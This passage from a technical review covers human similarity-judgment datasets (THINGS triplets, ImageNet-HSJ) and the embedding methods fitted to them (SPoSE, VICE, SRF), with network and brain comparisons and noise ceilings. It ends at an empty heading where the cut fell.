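The objects are also an uneven sample. Hebart and colleagues acknowledge in the THINGS-data paper that a list based on American English may over-represent some categories, which could bias the results. A category with many everyday words gets many entries, whether or not people see its members as very different. Food is the clearest case, as workers in the 2019 paper placed nearly 13% of the concepts in categories of food and drink. Only about 11% of the concepts are animate, even with people and body parts included, and about two-thirds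 are artificial. A list from another language would probably have a different mix, but the same exclusion rules would still leave out streets, doctors and newspapers.

The mix of objects matters because each object affects how people judge the others in a trial. WordNet classifies 174 of the concepts as animals, so for any pair of animals, 172 of the 1,852 possible third objects, or about 9%, are also animals. An average pair of animals appeared together in eight trials, and on average fewer than one of those included a third animal. In most of the others, people could group the two simply because both were animals. The dataset therefore contains a lot of evidence about how animals differ from other things, but little direct evidence about finer differences among animals.

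The same problem affects any category that makes up a small part of the list. Hebart and colleagues suggest restricting the third objects to one category, but so few trials meet this restriction that researchers need a fitted model to predict most of the answers.

### What is public

The choices and the dimensions that the team derived from them are free to download from the Open Science Framework, a repository for research data. The THINGS-data project also provides brain recordings of people viewing photographs from the same database, made with functional magnetic resonance imaging for three people and magnetoencephalography for four others. Researchers can therefore compare a network, the online choices and brain activity on the same kinds of object. The THINGS photographs are limited to academic use because many are from the web and probably under copyright.

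Of the 4.70 million choices, the researchers kept 125,101 answers to repeated triplets separate from the modelling data. A single answer to a triplet cannot show how much people disagree about it, so the team collected many answers to each triplet in three sets of 1,000.

| Triplets | Workers | Trials before exclusions |
|---|---|---|
| First 1,000 | different workers, 25 answers per triplet | 25,000 |
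| Second 1,000 | different workers, 40 answers per triplet | 40,000 |
| Second 1,000 again | each worker saw the triplet twice, 40 answers per triplet | 40,000 |
| Third 1,000 | different workers, 40 answers per triplet | 40,000 |

Different workers' answers to the same triplet give an estimate of the noise ceiling for a model that predicts people in general. Trials in which one worker saw the same triplet twice show how consistent individuals are. The two showings were at least 16 trials apart, to make the first answer harder to remember, but they came within the same short task. The team collected sets at different times partly to check that data quality stayed stable over the years.

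Some tools provide only part of the data. For example, cblearn, a Python library for comparison judgments, has a function that loads 146,012 THINGS choices, about 3% of the full set. Two studies that report using THINGS triplets may therefore have used very different amounts of data.

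## ImageNet-HSJ and the selection of informative comparisons, 2020

The THINGS triplets are random combinations of 1,854 photographs, one per object. In *Enriching ImageNet with Human Similarity Judgments and Psychological Embeddings*, Roads and Love (2020) collected judgments on 50,000 photographs and used a statistical model to choose which ones to show together. Their dataset, ImageNet-HSJ (for "human similarity judgments"), covers the validation set of ImageNet, the labelled collection that AlexNet and VGG were trained on. The validation set has 50 photographs in each of 1,000 classes, and researchers reserve it for testing classifiers.

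Roads and Love began with one photograph per class, choosing the one that the network VGG19 classified correctly with the most confidence, and then expanded the set to all 50,000 photographs.

| | First phase (version 0.1) | Full set (version 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 1,000 | 50,000 |
| Trials | 25,273 | 384,277 |
| Participants | 431 | 5,572 |
| Median time per trial | 7.85 s | 8.30 s |
| Largest share from one participant | 3.48% | 1.16% |

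### One screen, thirteen comparisons

Each screen shows a three-by-three grid of photographs, with a query in the centre and eight options around it. The worker clicks on the option most similar to the query, then on the second most similar. In one example, the query shows beer bottles, and the worker picks a plastic water bottle first and a moka pot second. Workers came from Amazon Mechanical Turk and did sessions of 50 trials, which took about ten minutes and paid roughly $8 an hour.

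The worker's answer places the water bottle closer to the beer bottles than each of the seven other options, and the moka pot closer than each of the six options not picked, which gives 7 + 6 = 13 comparisons. If the two picks were not ranked, there would be 12, by the k(n − k) formula that Wilber and colleagues used for their food grids. cblearn converts each trial into 13 comparisons and gets 328,549 from the first phase and about 5 million from the full set.

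The 13 comparisons from a trial are not independent. If the water bottle is closer than the moka pot, and the moka pot is closer than the other six, the water bottle is also closer than those six. Seven of the comparisons therefore imply the rest. A worker can answer a trial in only 8 × 7 = 56 ways, while 13 independent yes-or-no answers could combine in 8,192 ways. All 13 also come from one person at one moment, so a careless click or an unusual criterion affects several of them at once. Anyone testing a model on held-out data should therefore keep all the comparisons from one trial on the same side of the split.

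### Why random screens are mostly wasted

A screen of randomly chosen images has less than a 1% chance of including another photograph from the query's class. Roads and Love describe a typical screen that shows a fire truck, a banana, a squid, a tiara and five other unrelated things. People will probably answer such a trial at random or for reasons of their own. Even a consistent answer would reveal little about how a fire truck compares with other vehicles.

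Random sampling worked better for THINGS because it covered each pair of objects about eight times. The ImageNet validation set has 1.25 billion pairs, more than 700 times as many as THINGS. The 384,277 ImageNet-HSJ trials contain about 3.1 million pairings of a query with an option, so at least 99.7% of the pairs were never compared directly.

### The selection loop

Roads and Love's solution is active learning, in which the answers so far determine the next questions. Tamuz and colleagues had done this with a few hundred objects. The procedure starts with random trials and then repeats these steps:

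1. Fit three embeddings to all the answers so far, each with a different 5% of the data left out. Each embedding gives every image an average position and a variance around it, which measures how uncertain the position is.
2. Draw 828 query images. Images with uncertain positions are more likely to be drawn, but less so if they have often been queries before.
3. For each query, assemble 10,000 candidate trials from its 500 nearest neighbours in the current embeddings, favouring the most similar ones.
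4. Estimate how much each candidate's answer would reduce the uncertainty, and keep the best three per query, or 2,484 trials in all.
5. Add 828 "confirmation" trials, each with two options from the query's 500 nearest neighbours and six from outside them.
6. Divide the trials into 72 sessions, collect the answers and fit the embeddings again.

The embeddings predict a ranked answer in two stages. The probability of the first pick, a, is its share of the total strength of the eight options, and the probability of the second pick, b, is its share among the seven that remain:

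P(a first, b second) = [s(q,a) / Σ s(q,r)] × [s(q,b) / Σ_{r≠a} s(q,r)]

Here q is the query, r runs over the options, and the strength s is exp(−10 × distance). Each stage applies the softmax rule, with −10 times the distance as the similarity. Suppose the query is a cat, and one of the eight options is a dog at distance 0.1, while the other seven are at distance 0.3. The dog's strength is 0.37 and each of the others has a strength of 0.05, so the probability that the dog is picked first is about 51%.

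The value of a candidate trial is its expected information gain:

I = H(Z | D) − H(Z | D, T, y)

Z stands for the positions of the images, D for the answers so far, T for the candidate trial and y for its answer. H is the Shannon entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The second term averages over the possible answers because nobody knows the answer in advance. The gain is therefore how much the trial should reduce uncertainty about the positions.

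Computing this directly would mean refitting the embedding for every possible answer to every candidate. A standard identity gives the same quantity from predictions alone:

I = H(y | D, T) − average over Z of H(y | Z, T)

The first term is the uncertainty about the answer given everything known so far. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the positions were known exactly. Suppose a trial has two possible answers, and two arrangements of the images, A and B, are equally likely.

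| Chance of picking the dog under A | Under B | Uncertainty about the answer | Remaining if positions were known | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
| 50% | 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.47 bits | 0.47 bits | 0 |

The trial in the top row is worth showing because its answer would help decide between arrangements A and B. The trial in the middle row is like the one with the fire truck among unrelated objects. Its answer is just as hard to predict, but A and B both predict even odds, so the answer cannot favour either. A procedure that chose only the least predictable trials would choose many like this.

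Roads and Love average the gain over their three embeddings. In each round, they continue fitting the two embeddings that best predict the held-out answers and restart the third from scratch to avoid getting stuck on a poor arrangement.

### Catch trials and session weights

Four of the 50 trials in each session were catch trials, in which one of the eight options was a mirror image of the query. A worker scored 1 for picking the mirror image first, 0.5 for picking it second and 0 for not picking it. The average of these four scores became the session's weight. In the fitting, a trial from a session with weight 0.5 counted half as much as one from a session with weight 1.

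Roads and Love removed sessions with an average catch-trial score below 0.5, as well as individual trials that took under a second. Only workers who averaged above 0.875 could do another session. With four catch trials, the average moves in steps of 0.125, so this rule required a perfect score.

Someone clicking at random would get a perfect score in only one session in 4,096, but would score at least 0.5 in about one in ten, and those sessions would stay in the data with reduced weight. Catch trials are still stricter than the THINGS exclusion rules, which someone could pass by clicking at random slowly. However, a mirror image is easy to spot, so a participant could pass the catch trials while taking little care with the other trials.

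### How the networks scored

Roads and Love tested 12 networks. Their main measure is the share of the 13-per-trial comparisons for which the network places the same image closer to the query, where guessing gives 50%. They also calculated the rank correlation between each network's similarity matrix and one from the embeddings fitted to people's choices. These are some of the results with cosine similarity:

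| Network | Accuracy, first 1,000 images | Accuracy, all images | Rank correlation, all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 70.9% | 75.2% | 0.30 |
| ResNet152 | 70.4% | 75.2% | 0.29 |
| VGG19 | 69.8% | 74.6% | 0.27 |
| MobileNet | 67.5% | 72.8% | 0.23 |
| Xception | 56.3% | 67.2% | 0.04 |
| DeepCluster | 61.9% | 65.8% | 0.07 |
| Inception-ResNetV2 | 54.0% | 65.2% | 0.02 |

Networks that classified images better did not match people better. ResNet152 has about three times as many layers as ResNet50 but matched people no better, and Inception-ResNetV2, one of the stronger classifiers, came last. Roads and Love contrast this with the early years of deep learning, when better classifiers also corresponded better to human behaviour and brain data. They had expected DeepCluster, which learned without labels, to have more general representations and match people well, but it scored far below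 VGG16, a network of the same design trained on labelled images (74.4% on all images).

The evidence is fairly thin. Much of the pattern comes from the low scores of three related networks (Xception, InceptionV3 and Inception-ResNetV2), while the VGG and ResNet scores are nearly flat. Roads and Love also took features from only one layer of each network, and DeepCluster was their only network trained without labels. But later work supports the main finding, which fits what Muttenthaler and colleagues found about network size. *The challenge of representation learning* (2023) also found, with other datasets, that more accurate vision models did not predict perceived similarity better.

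The embeddings fitted to people's choices scored 81.7% on the first 1,000 images and 80.7% on the full set, which Roads and Love take as a sign that networks have substantial room to improve. These figures are not a noise ceiling, because the embeddings were fitted to the same choices they were scored on. Roads and Love expect very similar figures on held-out trials but do not report that test. That expectation may be optimistic for the full set, in which each image was the query fewer than eight times on average.

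### A collection that stayed unfinished

Roads and Love planned to release a version 1.0 once the embeddings stopped changing as new answers came in. The embeddings of the first 1,000 images had reached that point, but those of the full set had not. The similarity matrices of two embeddings fitted to the same data correlated at 0.81 for the first 1,000 images, but only 0.62 for the full set. The correlations between networks and people on all 50,000 images therefore depend on an embedding of human judgments that was still changing. The accuracy scores avoid this problem because they use people's choices directly.

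The 2dn log n rule from Haghiri and colleagues supports the same conclusion. With natural logarithms, the first phase has enough comparisons for about 24 dimensions, and the full set has enough for fewer than five. These figures are too high, because the rule does not account for the overlap among the 13 comparisons in a trial.

Version 1.0 seems never to have been released. The loading function in cblearn accepts only versions 0.1 and 0.2, and *PsiZ Datasets*, the dataset page for Roads's software, lists the collection without mentioning a final version.

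Researchers still use the unfinished data. Künstle and von Luxburg (2024) offer both versions in *cblearn* for testing embedding algorithms, a field they say lacks accessible real-world datasets. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*, which Roads co-wrote, turns each trial into six odd-one-out triplets, with the query as context. Each triplet contains the two images the worker picked and one of the six others, which counts as the odd one out.

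This conversion assumes that the two picks are more similar to each other than to the third image, but workers were not asked to judge that. A worker might match a beer bottle with cigarettes, because both are age-restricted, and with a soda, because both are drinks. If orange juice was among the other options, the conversion pairs the soda with the cigarettes and makes the juice the odd one out. The researchers acknowledge this assumption.

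Another difficulty is that only one person answered each trial, so the same researchers estimated a noise ceiling by grouping trials whose images came from the same classes. This makes differences between photographs of the same class look like disagreement between people.

### What active selection gains and costs

The argument for active selection is strongest when most random questions are nearly useless, as they are here. Evidence from other datasets is mixed. *Active Perceptual Similarity Modeling with Auxiliary Information* (2015) matched the accuracy of existing methods with a fraction of the responses, but it also used known features of the objects, so selection may not explain the whole reduction. *Uncertainty Estimates for Ordinal Embeddings* reports that in many simulations, elaborate selection schemes often did not significantly beat random choice. Much of the theory also assumes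 error-free answers, as *Active Ordinal Querying for Tuplewise Similarity Learning* (2019) points out, but people's answers are far from error-free. Roads and Love did not collect a comparable random dataset, so nobody knows how many fewer trials their method needed.

The drawback is that the model's early mistakes influence which comparisons people judge. If the embeddings place a photograph of a cat among furniture, most of its trials will offer furniture, and no answer to those trials can show that it belongs with other cats. The confirmation trials, a quarter of each round, are meant to correct this. But if all 49 other photographs of the cat's class lie outside its neighbourhood, the six outside options include one of them only about 0.6% of the time. The cat can still move towards other animals and then towards its own class, but this takes many answers.

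Selection also changes what a network's score means. Triplets with two images from the same class make up about 0.3% of all possible triplets, but they made up around 45% of the context-sensitivity researchers' converted data, where removing them left about 1.26 million of a possible 2.3 million triplets. Part of the excess arises because people tend to pick images of the query's class, but they could pick those images only because the selection had put them on the screen. A score of 75.2% therefore measures agreement on this mixture of close neighbours and is weak evidence of agreement on images drawn at random. Reweighting the trials would not easily fix this, because most possible trials had almost no chance of selection.

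Random trials have the opposite weakness, because they rarely contain images similar enough to test fine distinctions. Roads and Love set some aside to check whether their embeddings were improving, but for that reason declined to call them a test set.

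## From choices to dimensions that predict perceived similarity, 2019 to 2026

Each pair of objects in the THINGS triplets appeared in only about eight trials. Zheng and colleagues therefore fitted an embedding to all the choices at once, using a method they called sparse positive similarity embedding (SPoSE). The method uses only people's choices, not the photographs or the objects' names.

### The SPoSE algorithm

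Hebart and colleagues describe the 2023 version of the procedure in the THINGS-data paper:

1. Give each of the 1,854 objects a list of 90 random numbers between 0 and 1.
2. Take a batch of 100 triplets. For each triplet, compute the three dot products and turn them into choice probabilities with the softmax rule.
3. Measure how poorly the probabilities fit the choices, add a penalty for large numbers, and adjust the lists slightly to reduce the total. No number may fall below zero.
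4. Repeat with further batches, going through the training choices many times (1,000 times in the 2019 version).
5. Delete every dimension on which all objects score below 0.1.

The total that the procedure reduces is

loss = −Σ log P(chosen pair) + λ Σ x_if

Here x_if is the score of object i on dimension f. The first sum covers all trials, the second covers all objects and dimensions, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Zheng and colleagues tried a range of values for λ and kept the one that best predicted choices left out of the fitting.

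In the earlier example, the cat was (2, 0), the dog (1, 0.5) and the candelabra (0, 1), and the rule gave the cat and the dog a 73.6% chance of being paired. If a worker pairs them, the trial adds −log 0.736, or 0.31, to the loss. If the worker pairs the dog with the candelabra, the trial adds 1.81. Raising the cat's first score from 2 to 2.1 would reduce the 0.31 to 0.28 but increase the penalty by 0.1λ. If this were the only trial, the change would lower the sum of loss and penalty only for λ below about 0.25. A score therefore stays near zero unless enough choices support a higher one.

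The penalty also merges dimensions that duplicate each other. Suppose the cat and the dog both score 1 on each of two identical dimensions, which together add 2 to their similarity. A single dimension on which both score 1.41 also adds 2, but each animal's penalty falls from 2λ to 1.41λ. If the penalty used squared scores, both versions would have the same penalty and there would be no reason to merge. Because of this merging, the procedure can start with 90 dimensions and end with far fewer. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty may also merge two real properties that tend to occur together.

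### Why people can read the dimensions

Dot products alone do not determine what the dimensions mean, because rotating all the lists together leaves every dot product unchanged. A rotation of 45 degrees turns the cat into (1.41, 1.41), the dog into (0.35, 1.06) and the candelabra into (−0.71, 0.71). The three similarities are still 2, 0.5 and 0, so the predictions are identical, but neither number in a list now measures how animal-like or how shiny the object is.

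SPoSE rules out this rotated version because the candelabra has a negative score. The penalty is also larger, because the absolute values of the scores now add up to 5.66 instead of 4.5. With these constraints, each dimension can only add to the similarity of two objects, and most objects score near zero on most dimensions. A reader can therefore interpret a dimension by looking for what its highest-scoring objects share.

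The constraints do not guarantee a unique answer. Zheng and colleagues ran the fit 12 times with different random starting numbers and got between 47 and 50 dimensions. On average, about 39 dimensions from one run had a close match in another, with a correlation of at least 0.8.

In *Revealing the multidimensional mental representations of natural objects underlying human similarity judgements*, Hebart, Zheng and colleagues (2020) chose a 49-dimensional embedding in which the median object had non-zero scores on 14 dimensions. They found that just 6 to 11 dimensions per object, different ones for different objects, accounted for 95–99% of the model's performance. According to Riesenhuber's commentary, *How the mind sees the world*, participants in the study found most of the 49 dimensions easy to label and gave highly consistent labels, such as "food-related" and "red".

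Zheng and colleagues also predicted each dimension from 5,929 properties, such as "made of metal", that people had named for 638 objects. They did this for the 496 objects in both datasets. The median correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.58, so the named properties only partly explain a typical dimension.

The labels of the later 66 dimensions have less support than those of the original 49. One researcher wrote all of them after looking at the dimensions. The same researcher had labelled the original 49, and those labels mostly agreed with participants' labels.

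### Tests on other human data

For a harder test, Zheng and colleagues used the 48 objects for which they had collected every possible triplet. Each object came from a different category, so workers could not pair two animals or two tools. The researchers refitted the model without any trial that contained two of the 48, so the similarities among these objects could be predicted only from comparisons with other objects.

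The refitted model predicted 59.2% of the individual choices. Its predicted similarities correlated at 0.899 with the observed ones, which are less noisy than single choices because they average over the 46 possible third objects. The data are odd-one-out choices, although later work sometimes calls them similarity ratings, so the test shows that the model generalises to new combinations of objects but does not show whether it generalises to a different task.

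Several other tests used different tasks. Zheng and colleagues compared SPoSE with vectors of 300 numbers per object, derived from text and a dictionary of word senses.

| Test | SPoSE, 49 numbers | Text vectors, 300 numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Odd-one-out accuracy, all objects | 63.7% | 49.3% |
| Correlation with similarities of 48 objects | 0.899 | 0.389 |
| Assigning 318 objects to 23 categories | 84.6% | 84.6% |
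| Median correlation with typicality | 0.545 | 0.520 |

The first two comparisons favour SPoSE partly because the researchers had fitted it to answers from the same task. The text vectors did about as well on categories and typicality, though they used six times as many numbers. Typicality is how good an example of its category an object is, so people consider a robin a more typical bird than a chicken. SPoSE predicted typicality fairly well for weapons (0.69) and vehicles (0.67) but not for animals (−0.14). This fits the lack of trials that compare animals with one another.

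People can name the dimensions and also use them to rate objects. In a test Riesenhuber describes, people rated objects directly along the dimensions, guided only by example images with high and low scores. Their ratings could predict how similar people would judge pairs of the objects to be.

*Comparing the Multidimensional Mental Representations of Object Images and Object Nouns* repeated the odd-one-out task with words, collecting over 1.3 million choices about 1,388 nouns, and found 50 dimensions. The similarities from words correlated at 0.83 with those from the 49 image dimensions. Much of what SPoSE learned from the photographs therefore seems to concern the kind of object shown rather than details of the particular picture.

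### What tripling the data bought

From the first dataset, the researchers forecast about 66.5 dimensions using the curve a + b·exp(−cx), where x is the number of choices. They later ran SPoSE 72 times on the full dataset and kept the embedding whose dimensions reappeared most closely in the other runs. That embedding had 66 dimensions.

This is a good forecast, given that the final dataset was more than three times the size of the largest one used to fit the curve. But the curve predicts how many dimensions SPoSE will produce with more data, and that prediction could be accurate even if people do not use 66 properties to compare objects.

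Many of the 66 dimensions closely resembled the original 49. Some new ones split a mixed dimension, such as one that had combined plants with the colour green. Others were narrower, such as one for desserts instead of food in general. The penalty's merging effect would explain the earlier mixtures, because plants and green things overlap heavily and it takes many choices to tell them apart.

Overall accuracy did not improve. Hebart and colleagues report 64.60% for the original embedding and 64.13% for the new one, both a few points below the noise ceiling. One reason is that fewer than one in a thousand random triplets contain three animals, so a model could become much better at comparing animals with its overall score barely changing.

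The researchers therefore tested the embeddings on eight outside datasets of similarity within a category: two each for animals and vehicles, and one each for food, fruit, furniture and vegetables. Five came from ratings that Peterson and colleagues had collected. For each category, they calculated the similarity of each pair of objects using only third objects from the same category, then correlated the results with the human data. The new embedding did better on seven of the eight datasets, with a mean gain in correlation of 0.041.

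The gain is small for about 3.9 million extra choices, which cost nearly $20,000 in worker payments. However, the test probably underestimates how well both embeddings work, because it used photographs that the THINGS workers had not judged and SPoSE has only one list of scores per kind of object. The furniture set, for example, had 81 images but only 12 kinds of furniture, so every chair received the same scores.

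### VICE: adding uncertainty

SPoSE gives each object a single score on each dimension, with no estimate of the score's uncertainty. Variational interpretable concept embeddings (VICE), which Muttenthaler and colleagues introduced in 2022, replaces each score with a normal distribution. The distribution's mean is the best estimate of the score, and its standard deviation expresses the uncertainty.

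The program draws a random value from each distribution, sets negative values to zero and calculates the choice probabilities as in SPoSE. It then adjusts the means and standard deviations to fit the choices while keeping the distributions close to a prior, an assumption made before seeing the data about which scores are likely.

The SPoSE penalty corresponds to a prior in which small scores are the most common and larger ones become steadily rarer, but Muttenthaler and colleagues noticed that many of the actual scores were near zero and the rest were spread widely. They therefore used a "spike-and-slab" prior, which mixes a narrow normal distribution around zero with a wide one. This separates whether a property applies to an object from how strongly it applies. For example, a spoon and a candelabra are both metal, but the metal may be more prominent in one photograph.

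VICE uses the uncertainty to decide which dimensions to keep. For each dimension, it counts the objects whose score has at least a 95% probability of being above zero, after correcting for the many tests. It removes the dimension if the count is five or fewer. Suppose the dog's score for shininess has a mean of 0.5. If the standard deviation is 0.2, the probability that the score is above zero is 99.4%, so the dog counts. If the standard deviation is 0.4, the probability is 89.4%, so the dog doesn't count. Fitting stops when the number of remaining dimensions has not changed for 500 passes through the data.

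On the first THINGS dataset, with about 1.5 million choices, VICE was about as accurate as SPoSE (63.8% against 63.7%). But it needed fewer dimensions (an average of 44 against 52 over 20 runs), and its dimensions were more reproducible, with 87% having a close match in other runs, compared with 81% for SPoSE.

VICE's advantage over SPoSE was much larger with little data. With 5% of the training choices (about 70,000), SPoSE did only slightly better than guessing, while VICE did far better. The prior matters most when there are few choices to fit. In a separate dataset of 36 foods, the two methods had similar accuracy, but VICE found 5 dimensions and SPoSE found 16.

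Muttenthaler and colleagues also derived a formula for the number of choices needed to guarantee that an embedding generalises:

n ≥ [m·d·log(k + 1) + log(1/δ)] / (2ε²)

Here m is the number of objects, d is the number of dimensions, and k + 1 is the number of values each score can take after rounding. The formula guarantees, with probability 1 − δ, that the error rate on new triplets exceeds the rate on the training triplets by less than ε. With the suggested settings (k = 4, δ = 0.001 and ε = 0.1), 1,854 objects would require 7.3 million choices for 49 dimensions and 9.8 million for 66.

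That is more than anyone has collected for THINGS, and over five times the 1.37 million that the 2dn log n rule gives for 49 dimensions. The guarantee has to hold for every possible embedding, however badly it fits, so its formula is very conservative. In practice, SPoSE reached its best overall accuracy with 1.46 million choices.

### Similarity-based factorization

SPoSE and VICE learn from individual trials. *Similarity-Based Representation Factorization for Revealing Interpretable Dimensions in Representational Data* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026) presents SRF, a method that starts from a similarity matrix instead and can therefore also handle ratings, brain recordings and network activations.

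For the THINGS triplets, they first estimate each pair's similarity as

s = (times grouped + 1) / (times shown + 2)

A pair that people grouped in six of eight trials gets a similarity of (6 + 1)/(8 + 2), or 0.7. The added 1 and 2 prevent estimates of 0 or 1 based on only a few answers. SRF then fits lists of non-negative scores whose dot products match these similarities as closely as possible, ignoring any pair that never appeared. It has no sparsity penalty because excluding negative scores already tends to produce sparse lists.

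SRF chooses the number of dimensions by hiding some of the similarities and checking which number predicts them best. However, the visible similarities can determine the hidden ones. If there were only one dimension, the similarity of C and D would equal the similarity of A and C times that of B and D, divided by that of A and B. Predicting similarities that can be calculated this way does not test generalisation, and it tends to favour too many dimensions. Mahner and colleagues therefore fit SRF to only a sparse selection of similarities, too few to determine the rest.

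This procedure selected 35 dimensions for the THINGS triplets, about half as many as SPoSE. The accuracy was almost the same.

| Method | Choices | Dimensions | Odd-one-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPoSE, first dataset | 1.46 million | 49 | 64.60% |
| VICE | about 1.5 million | 44 on average | 63.8% |
| SPoSE, full dataset | 4.70 million | 66 | 64.13% |
| SRF | 4.70 million | 35 | 63.97% |

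The rows did not all use the same test triplets, so differences of less than a percentage point mean little. SPoSE scored 64.12% in Mahner and colleagues' own comparison. SRF also matched SPoSE's correlation of 0.90 on the 48 objects. Counting how often people grouped each pair, without recording the third object, therefore preserves nearly all the information that these models use to predict choices.

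These results leave open whether the other 31 SPoSE dimensions are redundant, because neither test has many trials within one category. Differences between types of dessert, for example, would barely affect either score. A fairer comparison would include the eight within-category datasets, where going from 49 to 66 dimensions helped. The range from 35 to 66 is also a reason not to treat any of these numbers as the number of dimensions in people's minds.

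### Predicting the dimensions of new images

All these embeddings cover only the images that people judged. SPoSE has a list of numbers for one photograph of a dog, but it can't calculate a list for another. Each new photograph would require new human judgments, which a model is supposed to make unnecessary.

In *Predicting human perceived similarity across a wide range of object categories*, Hebart, Zheng and colleagues (2018) addressed this with an early embedding of 36 dimensions, fitted to 831,960 choices. They trained a regression to predict each dimension as a weighted sum of a network's features, then computed similarities as dot products of the predicted scores. For a photograph of a new dog, for example, the regression would estimate how animal-like and how shiny it is, and those estimates would be used to compute its similarity to the candelabra.

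They used 4,096 features from the network VGG-16 and, separately, 300-number vectors for the meanings of the objects' names. To test the predictions, they divided the objects into ten groups and predicted each group from the other nine. They compared the method with the unchanged features and with Peterson and colleagues' approach, which gives each feature a weight. Each score is the share of the variation in human similarity judgments that a method explained.

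| Features | Unchanged | Weighted | Predicted dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 18.6% | 41.0% | 49.1% |
| Word meanings | 26.7% | 43.3% | 57.9% |

The word-based version did best, but it requires someone to name the object first. Its lead suggests that VGG-16 lacked information about what objects are, beyond how they look.

Later networks closed much of this gap. Researchers repeated the method with 53 networks and the 49 SPoSE dimensions. They set negative predictions to zero and calculated each pair's similarity by averaging its predicted choices over all possible third objects. The best networks were versions of CLIP, which learns by matching images with their captions. For the 1,854 photographs, the similarities from a version trained on two billion image–caption pairs correlated at 0.888 with those from SPoSE. Combining eight networks raised the correlation to 0.926. Both figures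 measure agreement with SPoSE's estimates rather than directly with people's choices.

Correlations with new human data were somewhat lower. The researchers used new odd-one-out choices for 48 new photographs of THINGS objects and 48 photographs of objects outside THINGS. The best correlation was 0.858 for a single network and 0.898 for the combination. The predictions also carried over to other tasks, with some loss. On three older, varied sets of images, which people had arranged on a screen or rated in pairs, the best correlations were 0.809 for a single network and 0.843 for the combination.

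Similarities calculated from people's ratings of the two sets of 48 along the 49 dimensions correlated with the choices at 0.804 and 0.838, no better than the 0.811 and 0.848 for a single CLIP network. Each dimension had only about 19 raters, so more raters might have done better.

The method worked poorly within categories. On Peterson and colleagues' separate sets of animals, automobiles, fruits, furniture and vegetables, no correlation exceeded 0.541. A better network may not solve this, because the regression can only predict the distinctions that the 49 dimensions contain.

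### Modelling brain responses

Predicted dimensions also let researchers study brain responses to photographs that nobody has judged. Contier, Baker and Hebart (2024), in *Distributed representations of behaviour-derived object dimensions in the human visual system*, used the THINGS brain scans of three people, who each saw 8,740 photographs of 720 kinds of object. They adapted a CLIP network to predict the 66 SPoSE dimensions for each photograph. They then modelled the response of each voxel (a small block of brain tissue in the scan) as a weighted sum of the 66 scores, and tested the model on scanning sessions not used to fit it.

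The weights show which dimensions go with stronger responses in each part of the brain. For instance, the head-related dimension went with stronger responses in regions known to respond to faces, and dimensions for grids and repetitive patterns did so in early visual areas. Other patterns were less familiar, including one for thin, flat objects. Most of the maps were similar across the three people and broadly similar in a separate dataset. The 66 dimensions predicted brain responses better than object categories did.

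The dimensions predicted responses across much of the visual system, including its earliest stages. In the THINGS-data paper, Hebart and colleagues had correlated similarity matrices for the same scans and found a match mostly in higher visual areas. The method may explain part of the difference, since a weighted sum of the dimensions can pick out one relevant dimension even if the overall pattern of similarities does not match.

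Using CLIP to predict scores for each photograph improved the brain model compared with giving every photograph of the same kind of object identical scores, but the predictions may also carry visual details that played no part in people's choices. A good prediction in early visual areas is therefore weaker evidence that those areas represent what people use to judge similarity. Collecting odd-one-out choices for some of the 8,740 photographs would help settle this.

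Brain scans of this kind are too slow to show when each property affects the response. *Dynamic representation of multidimensional object properties in the human brain* (Teichmann, Hebart and Baker, 2025) therefore applied dimensions derived from behaviour to magnetoencephalography data, which record changes within fractions of a second. The study modelled responses to single presentations of tens of thousands of images, far more than the 1,854 that people had compared.

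## How far people agree, and the ceiling this sets for models

SPoSE, VICE and SRF, which are fitted to millions of answers, each predict about 64% of the THINGS choices. The noise ceiling for these choices, the best score that disagreement between people allows, is about 68%, so the three methods can improve by only about 4 percentage points.

### The best single answer

Suppose 25 people judge the cat, the dog and the candelabra, and 22 pick the candelabra, 2 the dog and 1 the cat. Another 25 judge the knife, the table and the candelabra, and split 10, 8 and 7. A model that gives the commonest answer each time matches 88% of people on the clear triplet and 40% on the ambiguous one, an average of 64%. For N triplets,

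ceiling = (1/N) Σ max(p₁, p₂, p₃)

where p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the shares of people who pick each image in a triplet.

A model gains nothing by varying its answers. If it picked each image as often as people do, it would match 0.88² + 0.08² + 0.04² = 78.2% of the answers to the clear triplet and 34.1% to the ambiguous one, an average of 56.2%. Two people drawn at random would agree at the same rates. The ceiling is therefore higher than the rate of agreement between people, though the two are easily confused.

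Mistakes on clear triplets reduce a model's score far more than mistakes on ambiguous ones. Giving the second most popular answer instead of the most popular lowers the score from 88% to 8% on the clear triplet, but only from 40% to 32% on the ambiguous one. A model that scores close to the ceiling must therefore get nearly all the clear triplets right, but it may do little better than guessing on many of the others.

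### Why few answers make the ceiling look too high

The calculation above uses the same 25 answers both to find the most common answer and to measure how common it is. This biases the result upwards, because one image will usually come out ahead by luck even if people have no preference. If 25 people guessed at random, the leading image would get about 43% of the answers on average, which is more than the 40% in the ambiguous triplet. So people in general may have no preference among the knife, the table and the candelabra, and if they don't, no model could predict a new person's answer more than a third of the time. The 22–2–1 split is too uneven to be explained by luck, so nearly all the bias comes from ambiguous triplets.

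The bias depends heavily on the number of answers. If everyone guesses, the true ceiling for three options is 33.3%, but the estimates average as follows:

| Answers per triplet | Average estimate if everyone guesses |
|---|---|
| 2 | 66.7% |
| 3 | 63.0% |
| 5 | 55.6% |
| 25 | about 43% |
| 40 | about 41% |

In *Perceptual dimensions of wood materials* (2024), Filip, Lukavský and colleagues showed people videos of wood veneers and asked which of two was more like a third. They collected only four answers for each of 1,218 triplets. All four answers agreed for 47% of the triplets, three agreed for 36%, and the other 17% were ties. The more common answer had an average share of 82%, which the researchers use as an approximate ceiling. This is probably too high, because chance alone can produce a majority among four answers. Four coin flips per triplet would give an average share of 68.75%,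 although no model can predict a coin flip more than half the time. The researchers' VICE embedding predicted 76.9% of held-out answers, so the true ceiling is probably between 76.9% and 82%.

The ceiling in *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* may be more biased. Few of the paper's trials can share exactly the same combination of ImageNet classes, so many of the pooled groups probably contain only two or three answers.

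### The THINGS repeats

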